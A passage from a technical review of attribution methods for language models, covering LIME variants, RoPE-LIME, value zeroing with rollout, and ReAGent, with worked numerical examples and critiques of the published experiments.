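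They trace this to the combination of tiny weights and the ridge penalty. In an image with 20 regions, a sample with half of them masked has a weight of about 10<sup>−70</sup>. Even a sample with only one masked has a weight of about 10<sup>−7</sup>, and such samples almost never come up. With so little weight on the data, the penalty outweighs it and pulls every score toward zero, as it would with too few samples. In the three-word example, a ridge penalty of 1 would shrink the scores by a third if we used each of the eight masks once, but by less than 0.1% with 5,000 random masks.

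Tan and colleagues solve the problem by building the weights into the sampling, so that most masked images are close to the original and all count equally. This version converges to the same scores as LIME and was stable with 200 to 400 samples. The problem is probably less severe for text, because the text kernel gives a weight of 0.50 where the image kernel gives 10<sup>−70</sup>.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists instability among the method's main issues and points out that users can't tell whether it comes from LIME or from the model being explained. Repeating the explanation with new random seeds helps to separate the two. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), a study of how small edits to a text change LIME's explanations, judges those changes against the method's inherent instability. Repeating the explanation is also a useful precaution when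 comparing the scores of two tokens or two prompts.

### Explaining a generated token

To use LIME on a text generator, we replace the class probability with the probability of the target token, so that

$$f(x_z)=p(y_t\mid x_z)$$

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The target token also has to stay fixed, because if the model wrote a new continuation for every masked prompt, the outputs would be different texts rather than numbers that a regression can predict. Scoring an already generated answer under a changed input is called teacher forcing.

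The linear surrogate may fit log-probabilities better than probabilities. Refitting the three-word example to the logarithms of the same probabilities gives scores of 3.25 for "Japan", 0.90 for "capital" and −0.37 for "Paris", and the surrogate accounts for 99% of the variance instead of 86%. The fit improves because each word in this example roughly multiplies the probability of "Tokyo" by a constant, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. However, log-probabilities also give full weight to proportional changes in very small probabilities, even though these changes are unlikely to affect what the model writes.

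*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses log-likelihood in this way, but masks whole sentences of the prompt instead of tokens. It fits the linear model to the fall in the log-likelihood of one sentence in the answer. A second version, for commercial models that return only text, scores how much the newly generated text deteriorates. On biographies written from lists of facts, the log-likelihood version's top sentence was among the two highest-scoring sentences for one-at-a-time removal 76% of the time. The two methods therefore often agree, but this doesn't show that either is right.

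Inseq adapts its version of LIME from Captum. It does not support LIME for encoder-decoder models, such as many translation systems, if the user also wants scores for the words generated so far. Published LIME scores for a generator should state the number of samples, the masking rate, the replacement token, the kernel and the type of regression, because changing any of these can change the ranking. Some newer variants change the masking. For instance, *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with fluent text instead of deleting words.

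### RoPE-LIME: a distance designed for language models

The standard text kernel treats every word alike, so removing "the" takes a text as far from the original as removing "Japan" does. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) replaces this measure with a distance based on the vectors inside a language model.

RoPE, or rotary positional embedding, is a common way of telling a transformer where each token stands. It treats the numbers in a token's vector as pairs, each pair being a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle that depends on the token's position. RoPE-LIME describes each point by its length *r* and its angle *θ*. For a span of several tokens, such as a sentence, it averages the lengths and the directions. The distance between spans *a* and *b* is then

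$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_k(\bar r_{ak}-\bar r_{bk})^2+\sum_k(\bar\theta_{ak}-\bar\theta_{bk})^2}$$

where *k* runs over the pairs. To compare whole texts, Picov and Goru use the Relaxed Word Mover's Distance, which matches each piece of one text to the nearest piece of the other. The idea is that masking a span should not make the remaining text look different merely because its positions have shifted. One weakness of the formula as printed is that angles of 179° and −179° count as 358° apart, though they point in almost the same direction.

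They set the kernel width to the median distance in the sample, so a masked text at that distance has a weight of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37, and half of the texts have at least that weight. This prevents the near-zero weights that Tan and colleagues found with images.

RoPE-LIME also splits the work between two models. A closed commercial model answers the prompt once, and a smaller open model computes how well that fixed answer fits each masked prompt. This saves a great deal of money, but the scores measure how the answer depends on the prompt under the smaller model. They are faithful to the commercial model only to the extent that the two models respond to the prompt in the same way, which the paper does not test. The final scores are absolute values that add up to one, so, like Inseq's occlusion scores, they do not show the direction of each effect. Converted this way, the equal-weight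 probability scores from the three-word example would become 0.61 for "Japan", 0.25 for "capital" and 0.14 for "Paris".

Picov and Goru first compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier adaptation of LIME that generates new text for every masked prompt. On 50 questions from the MMLU benchmark, they labeled the five most influential words by hand and gave both methods 60 samples. RoPE-LIME's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51, against 0.37 for gSMILE. Its AUROC, the chance that a labeled word outranks an unlabeled one, was 0.56, against 0.43 for gSMILE. Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.50, so RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than chance on that measure.

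The second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions with annotated supporting sentences. Here Picov and Goru compared their sampling scheme, Sparse-K, with removing one sentence at a time:

| Sentences in the input | Examples | F1, one sentence at a time | F1, Sparse-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

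The gains are large, but the comparison favors Sparse-K. For each row, Picov and Goru report the best of many settings, apparently chosen on the same examples. In the last row, the second-best setting scored only 0.48. They say the number of samples grows logarithmically with the number of sentences, but in all the best settings, a multiplier proportional to the number of sentences cancels that advantage. For 11 sentences, the formula gives about 21 samples, assuming natural logarithms, which is nearly twice the 11 needed to remove each sentence once.

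Both tests also measure agreement with human labels, which is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Neither compares the RoPE distance with the ordinary cosine kernel while holding everything else fixed, so it is unclear how much the new distance contributes.

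## What does value zeroing reveal by silencing a token inside the attention layers?

Value zeroing perturbs the model internally and leaves the prompt whole, whereas RoPE-LIME uses a model's internal vectors only to compare masked texts. Mohebbi and colleagues designed value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* to measure how much each token draws on the others as a transformer builds that token's representation, one layer at a time.

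### Silencing one token in one layer

To score the influence of token *j* on position *i* in a given layer, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the intact text and keeps the vectors that enter the layer and those that leave it.
2. It sends the same vectors through the layer again, with the same queries, keys and attention weights, but sets token *j*'s value vector to zero in every head.
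3. It completes the layer as usual, including the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward step.
4. It measures the cosine distance between the new output at position *i* and the original output.

For a single head, the calculation is

$$z_i^{\neg j}=\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_{ik}\,v_k,\qquad C_{ij}=1-\cos\!\left(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\right)$$

Here *α<sub>ik</sub>* are the original attention weights, *x̃<sub>i</sub>* is the layer's original output at position *i*, and *x̃<sub>i</sub>*<sup>¬j</sup> is the output when token *j* contributes nothing. The other tokens keep their original weights, so the weights in the sum add up to less than one.

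In an example with invented numbers, the vector at the last position of the prompt "She left Paris for Japan's capital" enters the layer as (2, 0). To keep the sums short, the position attends to only three tokens, and we leave out the normalisation and feed-forward steps. Adding the three weighted value vectors to (2, 0) gives the original output, (1.8, 1.3).

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Output without its value | Score |
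|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.5 | (0.2, 0) | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.0004 |
| capital | 0.3 | (−1, 1) | (2.1, 1.0) | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.104 |

"Japan" has the lowest attention weight but the highest score, because its value vector is long and changes the output's direction. "She" gets half of the attention but has almost no effect on the output.

The scores are cosine distances, which are never negative, so a token gets a positive score whether it moves the vector toward "Paris" or toward "Tokyo". Cosine distance also doesn't measure changes in the output vector's length. That seems to matter little in practice, since Mohebbi and colleagues saw the same pattern in BERT when they switched to Euclidean distance or to a distance based on rank correlation.

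Earlier scores that combined attention weights with the length of the value vectors covered only part of the layer. Value zeroing compares the layer's final outputs, so it also accounts for the feed-forward step, which holds most of the layer's parameters.

Each layer produces a square table of scores, with one row for each position and one column for each silenced token. The blog post *value zeroing*, by one of the method's creators, describes these tables for RoBERTa on the sentence "Either you win the game or you ___ the game". In the first two layers, words mix mainly with their neighbours, though "either" and "or" also exchange information. In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two halves mix, such as the two uses of "game", or "win" and the blank. In layers 9 to 11, most positions draw on "win" and "or", and in the final layer there is hardly any mixing. This is only one sentence,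 which the author chose because the pattern was interesting, but the tables show detail that a single row of input scores can't.

### Why the attention weights stay fixed

Removing a token from the input also changes the attention weights, so Mohebbi and colleagues zero only its value vector.

The *value zeroing* post illustrates the argument with an example from earlier work by Madsen: "The movie is great. I really liked it." A sentiment classifier attends mostly to "great", but its confidence stays the same if a mask token replaces that word. The post attributes this to attention shifting to "liked", which is also positive. Occlusion would therefore score "great" near zero. Value zeroing does not let the attention shift within the layer, so it would presumably give "great" a high score.

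Both scores would be correct, because the methods measure different things. Occlusion tests whether the prediction would have changed without the word, and it wouldn't have, while value zeroing tests whether the word's content went into the representation the model actually built.

Because value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, its score leaves out a token's effect on where attention goes. In the table above, "She" receives half of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the output. If we removed "She", softmax would share its weight among the other two tokens, giving 0.6 to "capital" and 0.4 to "Japan". The output would move from (1.8, 1.3) to (1.4, 2.6), a cosine distance of 0.100. That is nearly as large as the value-zeroing score of "Japan" and over 200 times that of "She".

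This could matter in real models, which often give high attention weights to punctuation and other common tokens whose value vectors are short. Value zeroing scores these tokens as unimportant. They do contribute little content, but they also reduce the weight that every other token receives.

The score also leaves out effects on attention in later layers. Silencing "Japan" in layer 3 changes the vector at "capital", which would change that token's queries and keys in layer 4. But the method measures the change only at the output of layer 3, then tests layer 4 with the original run's vectors.

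The same choice arises in tests of attribution scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) defines a dynamic-routing test, in which the model recomputes its attention for the perturbed input, and a fixed-routing test, which reuses the attention from the original run. The paper describes dynamic routing as a test of which words could be useful to the model under changing conditions, and fixed routing as a local test within the original context. Value zeroing is closer to fixed routing, while occlusion, LIME and ReAGent let the attention change. A value-zeroing score might therefore look better or worse depending on the test.

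### Sentences with a known cue

Mohebbi and colleagues checked the scores on sentences where they already knew which word a model had to rely on. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they masked "do" and had the model choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" settles the choice, so they call it the cue.

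The experiment combined five BLiMP datasets on three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these museums"), and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to ("themselves" and "teenagers"). Half of the 4,276 sentences were used for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the right word 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must have been using the cue in nearly every sentence.

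For each layer, they scaled the scores at the masked position to add up to one. They then measured alignment with the cue by its share of the total score and by how high it ranked. Across all layers, value zeroing aligned with the cue more closely than the other context-mixing scores did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Value zeroing also aligned best on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two other models that read the whole sentence at once.

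The scores in between cover increasing amounts of the same layer. Accounting for the length of the value vectors greatly improved on raw attention. Adding the residual connection and the normalisation after it made the cue seem almost unused, but including the whole layer, with its feed-forward step, made the cue prominent again. A researcher who had stopped at the residual connection could have concluded that BERT does not use the subject of the sentence when it predicts the verb.

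Kobayashi et al. found that a token keeps considerably more of itself than it receives from other tokens. Mohebbi and colleagues respond that the part it keeps already includes information from other tokens, which its vector took in at earlier layers. So a model can use context heavily even when the residual share is large.

Cue alignment is stronger evidence than a person's impression that the highlights look sensible, because only one word, the cue, determines which form is grammatical. But it doesn't show which layers use the cue, so a score that ranked the cue first in every layer could be wrong about most of them. It also doesn't show whether the information reaches the masked position directly.

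The probing experiment addresses this. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property from a model's internal vectors. Here it had to tell from the vector at the masked position whether the missing word should be singular or plural. Mohebbi and colleagues measured how easily it did so by how far the vectors compress the list of correct labels:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{N\log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

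*N* is the number of examples and *K* is the number of classes, which is two here. MDL, the minimum description length, is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. Random guessing gives a compression of 1. In the fine-tuned BERT, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value zeroing also showed greater use of the cue in those two layers.

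They then correlated each method's cue alignment with compression across the layers:

| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention weighted by value-vector length | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but each figure comes from only 12 layers, too few to confidently separate 0.65 from 0.52. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because compression measures how much the vector has accumulated by a given layer, while value zeroing measures what the layer adds. Once the subject's number has reached the masked position, later layers don't have to add it again, so a good score should follow the increases in compression rather than its level. Compression also rises steadily with depth, so any score that does the same will correlate well with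 it. The match at layers 4 and 9 therefore seems better evidence for value zeroing than the correlations.

### From layer scores to input scores

A value-zeroing score in layer 8 measures the influence of position *j*, not of the word at that position. By then, the vector at "capital" may contain a lot of information about Japan. To get a score for each input token, we have to trace that information back through the layers below.

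The usual way to do this is rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for attention weights. It treats each score as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Multiplying the proportions along a path gives the amount that travels by that path, and adding up all the paths gives the total. If each row of a layer's table adds up to one, this is a product of matrices:

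$$R=C^{(L)}\,C^{(L-1)}\cdots C^{(1)}$$

where *L* is the number of layers. Suppose a generator has two layers and three positions: "Japan", "capital" and the final comma. The rows of invented scores are:

| Position | Layer 1: Japan, capital, comma | Layer 2: Japan, capital, comma |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| capital | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| comma | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |

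Information from "Japan" can reach the comma's final vector along three paths: from "Japan" itself in layer 2 (0.2 × 1), through "capital" (0.5 × 0.6), and through the comma's own vector (0.3 × 0.1). These add up to 0.53, compared with 0.29 for "capital" and 0.18 for the comma. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the same kind of sum for a small example. Averaging the two layers instead would give "capital" 0.40 and "Japan" only 0.15. The ranking reverses because averaging ignores the path through "capital".

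Rollout assumes that every position passes on its contents in fixed proportions. If 60% of the vector at "capital" comes from "Japan", then 60% of what "capital" sends to the comma also counts as coming from "Japan". But a real layer can be selective, so the value vector at "capital" might pass on the idea of a seat of government and almost nothing about which country.

There is reason to doubt that the fixed proportions are accurate. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow through them. On a small model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, attention flow's final-layer scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with gradient-based scores, compared with 0.54 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that rollout's strictness did not make it more accurate.

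Abnar and Zuidema average each layer's table of attention weights with an identity matrix, which assumes that a token keeps half of its old vector through the residual connection and takes half from attention. Mohebbi and colleagues call this assumption unjustified, but value zeroing doesn't measure how much a token keeps either, because it leaves the residual connection intact in every test. Anyone who rolls out the value zeroing scores must either leave this share out or choose a number for it.

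In a text generator, rollout favors the start of the prompt because no position can attend to later ones. Suppose every position in a three-token text draws equally on all the tokens it can see in every layer. After two layers, rollout gives the first token 0.61, the second 0.28 and the third 0.11. After 12 layers, the first token would have over 99.9% of the total. Adding a residual share slows this down but doesn't stop it. Abnar and Zuidema warn about the bias and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can see before applying rollout to a generator.

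The evidence on rolled-out value-zeroing scores is mixed even for models without this bias. Mohebbi and colleagues found that these scores correlated more strongly with the effects of blanking out single tokens than other methods' scores did. *DecompX* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that value zeroing performed poorly at scoring the inputs of RoBERTa, though it acknowledges that mismatched settings may have contributed. The layer scores therefore seem better supported than the input scores derived from them.

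### Value zeroing in a text generator

Mohebbi and colleagues tested only models that see the whole sentence. To apply the method to a generator, we take position *i* to be the last token of the context, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position. Tokens after position *i* always score zero.

Inseq does this for every generated token. By default, it zeroes all the heads in each layer and returns a separate score for each layer. Users can restrict the zeroing to one head, a range of heads or a different set in each layer, and can replace cosine with Euclidean distance. For translation models with an encoder and a decoder, Inseq can compute scores for all three kinds of attention: within the source text, within the translation, and from the translation to the source. Sarti and colleagues list value zeroing as the only one of the toolkit's four perturbation methods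 that can score intermediate layers.

Value zeroing compares vectors before the model turns them into probabilities, so the score doesn't depend on which token the software picks. If the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.50 and "Paris" 0.30, the scores at that step are the same whichever one the software picks. They differ only from the next step on, when the chosen word is part of the context.

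This makes the method unsuitable for some common questions. It can't explain why the model wrote "Tokyo" rather than "Paris", because its scores don't distinguish between the two. They also don't separate information that affected the prediction from information that was in the vector but made no difference. A high score for "Japan" means that the final position received some information from "Japan", which might have been the country, the start of a possessive or both.

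Inseq uses this independence to extract all the scores at the last generation step. Later tokens can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so one run over the finished text contains the original vectors for every step. Huang and Chan, who test value zeroing on Llama and Mistral, still describe it as computationally heavy because it needs many forward passes.

How to turn the layer scores into one number per token is a separate choice, and it can determine which token ranks highest, as in the example with "Japan" and "capital". Researchers who publish scores should state whether they come from one layer, an average or rollout.

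### Which of several cues does a generator use?

The BLiMP sentences have one cue each, but ordinary text often repeats the same information. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) used value zeroing to test which cue a model relies on when any one of several would be enough. They compared BERT with GPT-2, so the study also extends the method to a text generator.

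The texts were Wikipedia biographies, in which the model had to predict the last pronoun. One biography introduces Ron Masak as an American actor. Its next sentence begins "He began as a stage performer, and much of", and the correct next word is "his". The first name, the last name, "actor" and "He" all count as cues. The test set had 287 biographies for each number of cues from two to six, or 1,435 in total. The analysis included only the cases in which the model chose the right pronoun.

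BERT relied mostly on the earliest cues, starting in its middle layers. In GPT-2, later cues contributed more to the prediction vector and the first cue contributed least, with the largest difference near the final layer. Fine-tuning strengthened both patterns. Replacing the person's name with "he" or "she" changed neither pattern, so BERT's reliance on the first cue didn't depend on that cue being a name. Raw attention weights and attention rollout showed no clear pattern.

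Since value zeroing doesn't involve the prediction, Amirzadeh and colleagues added a second test that does. They changed every cue to the opposite gender ("Amy Willinsky is an American actress. She ...") and saved the value vectors from that text. They then ran the original text, replacing the value vector at a single position and layer with a saved one and keeping the attention weights unchanged. The score was the fall in the probability of the correct pronoun.

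The results of this test, called value patching, mostly matched those of value zeroing. Replacing the first cue reduced BERT's confidence the most, while replacing later cues reduced GPT-2's the most. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, where the first mattered more. Those cues are a first name and a last name, and the last name usually doesn't indicate gender. The agreement suggests that the information value zeroing detects affects the model's output, at least for this task.

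It is less clear that GPT-2 relies on the last cue word itself. By the later layers, the vector at "He" has probably absorbed information from "Ron" and "actor", so zeroing its value removes that information too. Value patching has the same problem, because the vectors it inserts come from a text in which every cue has changed. The results are therefore also compatible with GPT-2 using the last cue's position to gather information from earlier cues. Changing only the word "He" in the input would help separate the two explanations.

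The comparison has other limits. Unlike GPT-2, BERT uses the text after the pronoun. The pre-trained GPT-2 got only 67% of the pronouns right, compared with 87% for BERT, so restricting the analysis to correct answers removes many more of GPT-2's cases. Both models are small and old, and Amirzadeh and colleagues leave larger models for future work.

### Using the scores to train a translation model

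In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution scores are useful to another model. They took scores from two translation systems, Marian-MT and mBART, and fed them into the attention layers of a new student model as it learned to translate. If the scores capture how the source words relate to the translation, they should help the student learn.

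The study compared eight methods on translation into English from German, French and Arabic, with 220,000 sentence pairs for each language. It measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. With attribution scores from Marian-MT, the most helpful methods were value zeroing, attention weights and a gradient method applied to a hidden layer. With attribution scores from mBART, value zeroing helped most in every case. On French, it raised BLEU by 35.9 points to 63.0, while attention weights raised it by 32.6.

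These gains are far too large to be ordinary improvements in translation. In the main experiments, the scores come from running the teacher on the correct translation, and the student receives them during testing too, so they contain information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an idealised setting and use the BLEU figures only to rank the methods.

Even the ranking may reflect the student more than the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's scores and found that scores that were easier to reproduce helped the student more. The student also receives the scores through its attention layers, which probably favors methods whose scores resemble attention. They averaged the value-zeroing scores over layers, so the results don't test rollout. The study also leaves out occlusion, LIME and ReAGent, because many perturbation methods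 would have taken too long to run on so many sentences.

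## How does ReAGent build scores from repeated random replacements?

ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator) perturbs the text of the prompt, as occlusion and LIME do, and needs no access to the model's internals. Zhao and Shan designed it with commercial models in mind, whose APIs may provide the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights or gradients.

ReAGent is also meant to improve on the search procedure of Vafa and colleagues, which labels each token only as important or unimportant. That procedure needs a fine-tuned model, so its explanation may describe the fine-tuned model better than the original. ReAGent gives every token a numerical score, and it replaces tokens with real words so that the original model can process the text without fine-tuning.

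According to the ReAGent paper, no earlier method for text generators was known to be model-agnostic. That claim seems too strong, since the ablation tools that Miglani and colleagues added to Captum also need only the model's outputs.

### The algorithm

Given a model, a context and a target token, ReAGent works as follows:

1. It gives every context token a random starting score.
2. It runs a stopping test on the current scores, and returns them if they pass.
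3. It picks a random 30% of the context tokens.
4. It replaces them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions and leaves the other tokens alone.
5. It measures how far the target token's probability falls.
6. It raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the others, by an amount that depends on the fall, and goes back to step 2.

Each round therefore takes one run of the model for the update and another for the stopping test. The random choice in step 3 doesn't depend on the current scores, so ReAGent doesn't focus on the tokens that have scored highest so far. It is recursive only in that each round adds to the scores from the previous round.

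RoBERTa can predict the word that was already there, which leaves the text unchanged at that position, but the update still treats the token as replaced.

### One update

Write *s<sub>i</sub>* for the running score of token *i* and Δ*p* for the fall in the target's probability. The update is

$$s_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}s_i+\operatorname{logit}\!\left(\dfrac{1+\Delta p}{2}\right)&\text{if token } i \text{ was replaced}\\[2ex]s_i-\operatorname{logit}\!\left(\dfrac{1+\Delta p}{2}\right)&\text{if it was kept}\end{cases}\qquad \operatorname{logit}(u)=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

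Δ*p* ranges from −1 to 1, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1, where the logit function is defined. A softmax over the running scores then gives the attribution scores.

Suppose the context has ten tokens, ReAGent replaces three of them, and the target's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Then Δ*p* is 0.40, the fraction is 0.70 and its logit is 0.85. ReAGent adds 0.85 to the running score of each replaced token and subtracts 0.85 from the score of each of the other seven. If all the running scores were zero before this update, the softmax then gives each replaced token 0.233 and each of the others 0.043.

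If a replacement makes the target more likely, the signs reverse. A rise in the target's probability from 0.60 to 0.80 subtracts 0.41 from the score of each replaced token and adds 0.41 to the score of each of the others. In the earlier prompt, "Paris" makes "Tokyo" less likely, so its running score would tend to fall below those of words that make no difference. After the softmax, though, "Paris" and the irrelevant words may all have scores close to zero. This is less misleading than the absolute values in Inseq's version of occlusion, but a reader still can't see that "Paris" made "Tokyo" less likely.

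### Telling the replaced tokens apart

One update adjusts the scores of all three replaced tokens in the same way, so it is impossible to tell from a single round which of them caused the fall. Separating their effects requires more rounds with different random choices of tokens to replace.

Take the ten-token context "She left Paris for Japan's capital, which is", and suppose for simplicity that "Japan" is the only word that matters. Replacing it lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.60 to 0.20, whatever else changes. With running scores that start at zero, four rounds might go like this:

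| Round | Replaced tokens | Fall in probability | Japan | She | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She, for, Japan | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 2 | She, left, is | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | left, Japan, which | 0.40 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Japan, capital, comma | 0.40 | 2.54 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

After round 1, "She" has the same score as "Japan". It loses this score in rounds 3 and 4, because the probability falls while "She" is still in place. Round 2 gives the most direct evidence that "She" doesn't matter, but it doesn't affect the scores, because the update is zero when the probability doesn't change.

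The gap between two tokens' running scores can change only in rounds that replace one of them and keep the other. If each round replaces three of ten tokens, this happens to a given pair in 47% of rounds. The chance that every round has either replaced both tokens or kept both is about 4% after five rounds and 0.2% after ten. A few rounds can therefore be enough to separate the two scores, but reliable scores take more.

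Replacing several tokens at once also lets ReAGent detect redundant evidence, as LIME does. If either "Japan" or "yen" were enough for the model to predict "Tokyo", both tokens' scores would still rise, because ReAGent replaces both in about one round in 15 and the probability of "Tokyo" would fall in those rounds.

Replacing a larger share of the tokens in each round covers the context faster but makes it harder to tell which token caused a fall in probability. In a 36-token context, ten rounds at 30% would leave about one token never replaced, compared with about 13 at 10%.

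### Adding up without averaging

The published equations add every update to a running total without dividing by the number of rounds. The gaps between the tokens' totals therefore keep growing, which makes the softmax sharper the longer the loop runs.

Suppose that replacing "Japan" lowers the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.40, while replacing "capital" and keeping "Japan" lowers it by 0.20, and that no other word matters. With three replacements among ten tokens, the gap between the two running scores grows by 0.21 per round on average. This leads to the following ratios between the final scores:

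| Rounds | Score of "Japan" divided by score of "capital" |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 62 |
| 50 | about 30,000 |

After 50 rounds, "capital" looks irrelevant, although replacing it removes a third of the target's probability. Dividing the running scores by the number of rounds before the softmax would keep the ratio between the two words' scores at about 1.2 however long the loop ran, but the words would then look almost equally important. Neither version shows that one word's effect is twice the other's.

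Adding up the updates also favors tokens that are replaced more often by chance. Suppose every set of three replacements lowers the target's probability by 0.20, so no token matters more than any other. After 100 rounds, a typical gap between two running scores (one standard deviation) would be 5.5, and the softmax would give one token about 250 times the score of the other. This affects LIME less because its regression compares average outputs with and without a token.

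Real differences between the tokens' scores grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while differences due to luck grow only with the square root of that number. A long run should therefore tend to rank the tokens correctly, even though the sizes of the scores mean little.

Users can check for this problem by running an implementation on the same prompt for different numbers of rounds. If the top token's share keeps rising toward one, the code is probably adding up the updates without dividing.

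### The stopping test

The loop ends when the high-scoring tokens are enough to keep the target among the model's most likely predictions. In the main description of the method, Zhao and Shan test this by replacing the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens, again with RoBERTa's predictions, and running the model on the result. They stop if the target is among its three most probable next tokens.

In one example from the ReAGent paper, the narrator of the prompt arrives in Tennessee, mentions a call with her husband and ends by saying that she is staying in her favorite city. GPT-2 continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gives high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", and these two words could plausibly be enough to pass the test.

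This is a loose test of sufficiency. The target could still pass if its probability fell from 0.60 to 0.05, provided that no more than two other tokens were more likely. But if the software sampled a target from further down the model's ranking, the test might fail even with the whole context in place, and the loop would then probably run until it reached its limit.

To pass, the top group also needs to contain only one sufficient set of tokens. If either "Japan" or "yen" is enough to pass, the loop can end as soon as one of them is in the top group, whatever the other's score. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a token, especially when the context repeats the same information.

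A more serious problem is that the published algorithm runs the test before the first update. If the random starting scores happen to pass, ReAGent returns them unchanged. How often this happens depends on what the target needs:

| What is enough to keep the target in the top three | Chance of passing at once, keeping 3 of 10 tokens | Chance of passing at once, keeping 5 of 36 tokens |
|---|---|---|
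| One particular token | 30% | 14% |
| Either of two tokens | 53% | 26% |
| Two tokens together | 7% | 2% |

These figures assume that the replacement words never supply the missing evidence. RoBERTa can sometimes predict the original word from its surroundings, so the real chances may be higher. The effect is largest for targets that are easy to predict, since almost any set of tokens is enough to predict them.

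Stopping after a few rounds also leaves the scores partly dependent on their random starting values. Zhao and Shan do not specify how they draw these values. If they come from a standard normal distribution, two tokens will typically start about 1.4 apart. A fall of 0.40 in the target's probability changes that gap by 1.69 in one round, which is enough to reverse it. But if the target's probability starts at 0.05, no replacement can lower it by more than 0.05, so a round that lowers it changes the gap by at most 0.20. It would take about seven such rounds to cancel the typical starting gap.

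The loop took between 108 and 364 rounds on average, depending on which of the study's six models was used. The standard deviation was larger than the average for five of the six. The smallest GPT-2 model, for instance, averaged 244 rounds with a standard deviation of 633. This suggests many runs stop well before the average and a few go on for thousands of rounds.

Scores for different generated tokens can't be compared directly, because ReAGent runs a separate loop for each one and a longer loop produces a sharper distribution. If "Japan" scores 0.95 for one generated token and 0.40 for the next, the model may have relied on it more for the first token, or the first loop may have run longer.

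### Averaging over three runs

To deal with the randomness, Zhao and Shan run the procedure three times with different random seeds and average the scores. They leave out any run that has not stopped within 1,000 rounds, but do not explain what happens if all three runs reach that limit.

Averaging three independent runs divides the standard deviation of random errors by 1.7, so more than half of it remains. If a run's starting point passes the test by luck, that run adds only noise to the average. When one token is decisive and the test keeps five of 36 tokens, the chance that this happens in at least one of the three runs is 36%.

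The average is also hard to interpret when each run gives nearly all of the score to one word. Suppose two runs favor "Japan" this way and the third favors "capital". The averages are then about 0.67 and 0.33. These numbers only reflect how many runs favored each word, not that "Japan" matters twice as much. Publishing the three sets of scores separately, with the number of rounds in each, would make this visible.

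### Settings in the paper and in Inseq

In 2024, Sarti and colleagues listed ReAGent among the methods supported only by their toolkit, Inseq, so many users probably know it through Inseq. Inseq's defaults mostly follow the ReAGent paper, but the paper gives more than one value for several settings.

| Setting | Zhao and Shan | Inseq's default |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens replaced for each update | 30% in the main experiments; both 10% and 30% in their recommendation | 30% |
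| Tokens replaced in the stopping test | The lowest-scoring 70%, or "top five unimportant tokens" | All except the five highest-scoring |
| Rank the target must reach | Top three | Top three |
| Maximum number of rounds | 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Repetition | Three runs, averaged | 16 probes in parallel |

The largest discrepancy is in the stopping test. For a 36-token prompt, replacing the lowest-scoring 70% leaves 11 original tokens, while replacing all but the top five leaves only those five. The phrase in the table literally means replacing just the five least important tokens, which would leave 31 and make the test very easy to pass. Zhao and Shan also refer to a "rationale size" of five to eight tokens, which fits keeping five, so Inseq's choice seems the most reasonable reading of their experiments.

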